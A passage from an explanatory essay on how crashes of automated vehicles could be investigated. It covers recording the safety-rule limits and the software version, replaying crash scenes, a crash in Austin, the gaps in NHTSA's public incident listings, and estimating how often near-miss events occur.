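The record should include the limits because they can change from place to place. Weast describes them as adjustable to what each society expects of drivers. If the record says only "RSS-compliant", nobody can check whether the vehicle was driving on an icy street with limits meant for a dry motorway. The record should include the software version for the same reason.

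If all the comparisons match and the vehicle still crashed, investigators should check whether the proof covers that kind of crash. They can then replay the scene with a different response, as Xiao and colleagues do, or with a lower approach speed. Replaying the approach requires data from well before the danger threshold. In the Santa Monica crash, for example, the dispute is about how fast the car was going before the girl came into view.

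The short report on the February crash in Austin lacks the details needed to explain it. According to the report, the van was waiting for the light to turn green when the pickup driver honked and hit it. The driver may have been impatient, or the light may already have changed without the van detecting it. Camera footage and the state of the light in the van's representation of the scene would settle the question.

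The public federal listings give the date, place, speed and whether the automated system was engaged, sometimes with a short narrative. They don't include any of the four kinds of data in usable form. NHTSA's May 2026 notice, *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, requests approval to keep collecting the reports for three more years, with modifications. Companies may object to publishing raw recordings, which contain trade secrets and images of bystanders, but they could give the recordings to an independent investigator.

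Developers could also keep the same data for every dangerous situation that ends without a crash. If lead vehicles exceed B once every 10,000 hours, a hundred vans each driving 50,000 miles a year at an average of 30 mph would record about 17 such events a year. At one fatal crash per million hours, the same fleet would have a fatal crash about every six years.
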